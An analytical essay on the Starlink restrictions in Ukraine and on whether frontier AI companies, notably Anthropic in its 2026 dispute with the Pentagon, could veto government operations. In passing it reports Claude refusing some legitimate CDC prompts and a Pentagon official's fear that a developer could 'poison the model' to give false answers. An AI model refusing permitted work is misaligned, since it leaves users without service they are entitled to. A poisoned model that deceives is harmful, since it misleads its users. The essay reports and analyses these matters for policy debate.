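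A second military source told Myronyshena that by then it was causing very high drone losses on some strike missions and had forced the military to cancel others. The affected drones included the Fire Point FP-2, which can carry up to 200 kg and fly up to 700 km. Ukraine uses drones of this class against launch sites, radar stations, and fuel and weapons depots in occupied territory, so a cap that applied only there would directly affect these drones.

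The effect on air defence is less clear. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, 12 times as many as in August. Zelensky blamed the cap for letting these drones through to electrical substations. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, expected the cap to put more strain on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles. But most of the substations Ukraine defends are in territory it holds, where the senior officer said there was no cap. The restricted area may have shrunk after mid-November, when Zelensky was still reporting limits along the front line. The interceptors may also have needed to fly fast over occupied areas to catch the drones early.

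### Ownership, control and responsibility

In 2022, Ukraine knew whom to ask about Starlink coverage near Crimea, because SpaceX owned and ran the network, and Musk made the decision and told Fedorov himself. By October 2026, it was no longer clear that the same party owned the network, ran it, made the decisions and informed Ukraine of them.

Formal ownership of the system is divided. Ukraine owns terminals that donors gave it, SpaceX owns the Starlink constellation, the US government owns some dedicated satellites, and the Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer. Musk's statement that the government owns Starshield leaves out most of this. Even where the government does have ownership, a drone crew can't tell from that who changed its settings.

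Operating control here means being able to change Starlink's speed, and all the evidence points to SpaceX having it. The company managed the network, and Trump credited Musk with restoring the speed. The US government may well have had the contractual right to give SpaceX instructions, but nobody has produced an instruction showing that it used that right.

No one accepted political responsibility for the restrictions, which would have meant explaining the decision and bearing the consequences. Musk referred questions to the government, and Rubio said that the United States and Trump had "nothing to do" with Starlink's decisions. A senior European official said on 22 October that Ukraine had still not received a clear official explanation of who had ordered the restrictions or why.

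This mattered because Ukraine needed different things from different parties. Only SpaceX could restore the connection, only the Pentagon could enforce its contract, and pressure from Congress or voters works only on someone who admits making the decision. Each could say the problem was someone else's. The contracts gave Kyiv more parties to appeal to than it had in 2022, but restoring the speed still took about ten days and, reportedly, a personal request from the president.

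Full government control would not necessarily have been better for Ukraine. Washington cut off Ukraine's access to US intelligence in early 2025 while trying to force progress in peace talks. In October 2026, Kyiv said it had again gone several days without vital intelligence on incoming ballistic missiles, but the United States denied withholding it. Removing Musk from the decision would have made it easier to identify who was responsible, although a government can also deny responsibility.

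### The inquiries

In October a bipartisan group of nine senators, led by Jeanne Shaheen, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether "actions or decisions by the Department of Defense or its contractors", including SpaceX, had contributed to the disruption. They also raised the Pentagon's oversight of its contracts and its responsibility to keep essential services running. Representative Mike Turner, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, called for a congressional investigation, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, announced his own inquiry.

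*Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* (Bellini, 2026) reported on 13 November that senators were still demanding to know who had ordered the speed cap when it returned. The most useful evidence would be the message that reportedly told the Pentagon's leaders to have the service slowed. Its date and sender could show whether the White House was giving an order or passing on a decision Musk had already made.

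## What does the Starlink case imply about frontier AI companies?

The Starlink case implies that an AI company could veto a government's operations if the company still controls the service and the government has no alternative. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have that power over only some customers. The US military has copies of Anthropic's model Claude on its own systems, and a federal court found that the company cannot switch them off. A foreign government that uses a model over the internet is much closer to Ukraine's position.

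### The argument by analogy

People who argue from Starlink to AI rarely set out the steps. They are roughly these:

1. SpaceX kept control after delivery, so it could limit or end a service that Ukraine was already using.
2. Ukraine depended on that service and could not replace it quickly.
3. SpaceX could therefore veto Ukrainian operations that needed Starlink.
4. Frontier AI companies also keep control after delivery, and governments are coming to depend on them.
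5. So these companies can veto government operations too.

The first three steps hold up well for September 2022, although the third also assumes that Ukraine could not compel SpaceX to cooperate. The fourth is a factual claim about how a particular customer gets its AI, so its truth can vary from army to army.

In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Ian Bremmer calls Musk's decisions in Ukraine "technopolarity in action". Technopolarity is his term for technology companies wielding powers that used to belong to states. He thinks AI widened the companies' lead, because only a few of them have the data, computing power and talent to build advanced models. More recently, he worries that company and state power are fusing, as technology leaders shape public policy while keeping their businesses. The October 2026 speed cap fits this worry better than his earlier view, because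 reporters still can't establish whether Musk or the White House decided on it.

HotAir's essay *Who Controls the Kill Switch?* (May 2026) also applies the case to AI. It mainly argues that software vendors, unlike tank makers, keep control of their products after delivery, so replacing Musk with a more patriotic chief executive would change nothing important. SatNews' *The Pentagon's Faustian Bargain* (2025) is concerned with Musk in particular. It warned, after the Pentagon added models from his AI company, xAI, to its GenAI.mil platform, that xAI, SpaceX and Starlink together were becoming a single point of failure.

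Other writers apply the Starlink case, or the same reasoning, to technology companies in general. Time blamed governments for handing communications networks to business without expecting the networks to matter in a war. War on the Rocks warns that a boardroom decision can amount to a "de facto veto" on a state's military operations, and names SpaceX alongside Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says armies' command and control is becoming dependent on private cloud computing and intelligence software. These arguments support the first two steps, but they don't show that a company such as Anthropic is in SpaceX's position.

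Several retellings get the facts wrong. Verfassungsblog (2025) says Musk disabled Starlink during the attack, a claim Isaacson withdrew in 2023. Bremmer writes that "even the Pentagon" couldn't change Musk's mind, though there is no good evidence that it tried. The argument still holds despite these errors, because a company can exercise a veto just by refusing a request.

HotAir's essay makes a more important mistake. It says SpaceX was already running a whitelist and speed limits when Musk refused coverage near Crimea, and treats this as proof that one man was governing the battlefield. Both measures date from early 2026, and the whitelist, which Ukraine requested, is an example of a supplier sharing control with its customer.

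### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the government use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human oversight, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons.

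On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, a defence contractor, whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic has called the question routine, but it alarmed Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering. At the time Claude was the only AI model cleared for classified settings. Michael recalled thinking, "What if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use in question.

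On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the clause. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier from defence work. Hegseth also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

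Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. No American company had received the designation before, according to *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (Rinehart, 2026). Meanwhile, the armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

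According to The Republic, Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted "all lawful use". OpenAI's acceptance may mean less than it seems, because the company announced on 28 February that the Pentagon had agreed to three limits on its models, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) says it is unclear why the Pentagon would accept such limits from OpenAI and reject them from Anthropic, unless the two sides read them differently.

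Two courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It noted that Michael had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

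That designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

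### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Access returned on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) treats the episode as separate from the dispute over the two contested uses.

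The government told Anthropic to use the control it still had over its models after delivery, and customers lost access to them for nearly three weeks. The veto was not Anthropic's own, but the company's unwillingness would not have helped a customer who had built work around the models.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Elected leaders and their commanders are accountable for a war in a way that company directors are not. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calls the Pentagon's methods terrible but accepts this principle. He writes that Raytheon does not choose the targets for its missiles, and that if every contractor could veto particular uses, company boards would shape military doctrine.

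Michael also had a practical objection. When he raised scenarios during the talks, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, Anthropic offered an exception each time, but he said he couldn't predict everything the Pentagon might need AI for over the next 20 years.

These exceptions are the part of the dispute that most resembles the Crimea case. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. Under that arrangement, an American officer could have had to text a company during an attack, as Fedorov did. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

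The case for allowing refusals is that "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does. AI can combine scattered, individually harmless data into detailed pictures of millions of people's lives at once, and Congress has not updated the law to address this. A supplier's refusal can at least make the government find another supplier, and in this case it also made the dispute public. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over the same two issues and said they had "deserved more deliberation than they got".

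However, Musk could defend his Crimea refusal in the same way. He also thought a government was about to do something dangerous and declined to take part. Timing is a better reason to distinguish the cases. The SBU found out about the limit near Crimea when its boats disappeared, whereas Anthropic's limits were in the contract before any operation. The Pentagon could therefore plan around them or buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

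Rinehart sensibly argues that the state can reasonably decide which lawful military uses it wants and buy from another supplier if a company won't agree, but that it should not punish the company for refusing. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the government's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, suppliers will have little practical freedom to refuse.

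### Where the analogy holds

Whether a supplier really has a veto depends on whether the customer can run its own copy of the system, how many substitutes exist, whether the customer is the supplier's home state, and whether the user can see a restriction.

| | Crimea, 2022 | Speed cap, October 2026 | Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Export controls, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own copy?** | No | No | Yes, of versions already delivered | No |
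| **Substitutes** | None at that scale | Few; ordinary Starlink had a similar cap | Three rivals, slow to bring in | Rival models, under the same government |
| **Home state or foreign?** | Foreign | Foreign user; home state pays | Home state | Home state gave the order; customers anywhere could lose access |
| **Visible?** | Loss visible, reason unclear | Effect visible, origin disputed | Yes, in the contract | Yes |

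The biggest difference between Starlink and the Pentagon's Claude (first row) is that Starlink dishes need SpaceX's network, while the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The company also cannot see what users type. The usage policy is a written promise that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. This removes most of the basis for Michael's fear that the company would turn the software off during a mission.

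An AI company can still limit how a government uses its model, because the model can come with refusals already trained in. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it, which gives them a chance to catch such refusals.

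Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote kill switch, but the judges were more worried about access to new versions and answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Their concern is reasonable, because an army that can't get new models will fall behind. But withholding a new version, like withholding the next arms shipment, would do harm only over months, while Musk's refusal took effect the same night.

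Most customers don't have the Pentagon's arrangement and send requests to a model on someone else's computers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect what Anthropic considers harmful use as it happens, and sometimes intervene. The fourth step of the argument is therefore true for a ministry or army that uses AI this way.

Substitutes are easier to find for AI than for Starlink, but switching is slow. A senior official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Each new system needs security approval, and even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months", according to an expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Staff also have to learn how the new model tends to fail. So the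 Pentagon did depend on Claude in January 2026, though largely because it had approved only one supplier for classified work.

The analogy is weakest when the customer is the company's home state. Ukraine could only ask Musk, whereas the US government could threaten Anthropic with two laws, exclude it from defence work and, in June, have its models withdrawn. Whatever veto the company had, using it had severe consequences. Foreign governments have none of these powers, and the US government's decisions can affect them as well as the company's.

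Tampering with an AI model could be harder to detect than a Starlink cutoff. A drone crew notices at once when the connection drops. Michael worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it deliberately gave false answers, and users might not notice that for a long time. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic did this or planned to. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the risk is a reason to test every supplier's models rather than to exclude one company.

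### What could governments do about it?

Binding contracts are the most common proposal. SpaceX had no military contract covering its service when Musk refused coverage near Crimea, and Fortune's *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?* (2023) reported that Frank Kendall, then US Air Force secretary, wanted explicit assurances in future contracts. For AI, the Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* calls for the right to stop a system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one and keep operating if the relationship with the vendor fails. These rights would be valuable, and a government that holds a copy of the model could use them. Starlink has no equivalent, because nobody can freeze a version of a satellite network and run it without the operator.

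Contracts are worse at settling what AI should be used for. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions before it demanded their removal, and OpenAI announced changes to its own deal on social media after a backlash, as Lawfare reported. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, calls for legislation instead. Wildeford agrees, and suggests reliability standards, incident reporting and legal limits on AI surveillance. Such laws would give companies less reason to write their own limits, but would bind only the American government, so foreign customers would gain little.

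Having several suppliers reduces dependence on any one of them. Michael said he wanted all of the leading companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy". This would protect the Pentagon if one company refused to cooperate, as long as the Pentagon kept the alternatives approved and its staff trained to use them. A foreign government would still be exposed to Washington's decisions if all the suppliers were American. In 2026, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to Lawfare's October analysis.

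A foreign government would be safer running a model on its own computers, even if that model were older or weaker. It would need the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and people who know how to run it.

States could also build their own models. Wildeford wants Congress to fund military-grade AI that can withstand manipulation and follow a commander's intent. But only a few companies now have the resources to train the best models, and most states could not match them. States could more realistically test and run models that others have trained. Rinehart faults the Pentagon for demanding broader rights over AI while dropping testing requirements and passing up joint research that would have built its own expertise.

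Nationalisation has had little serious discussion in this debate. A blog post, *Nationalize Starlink*, proposes it for SpaceX's network, mainly because its author distrusts Musk. Public ownership would end a private owner's veto, but it would still have left Ukraine dependent on Washington. A nationalised AI company would also no longer be able to refuse the government.
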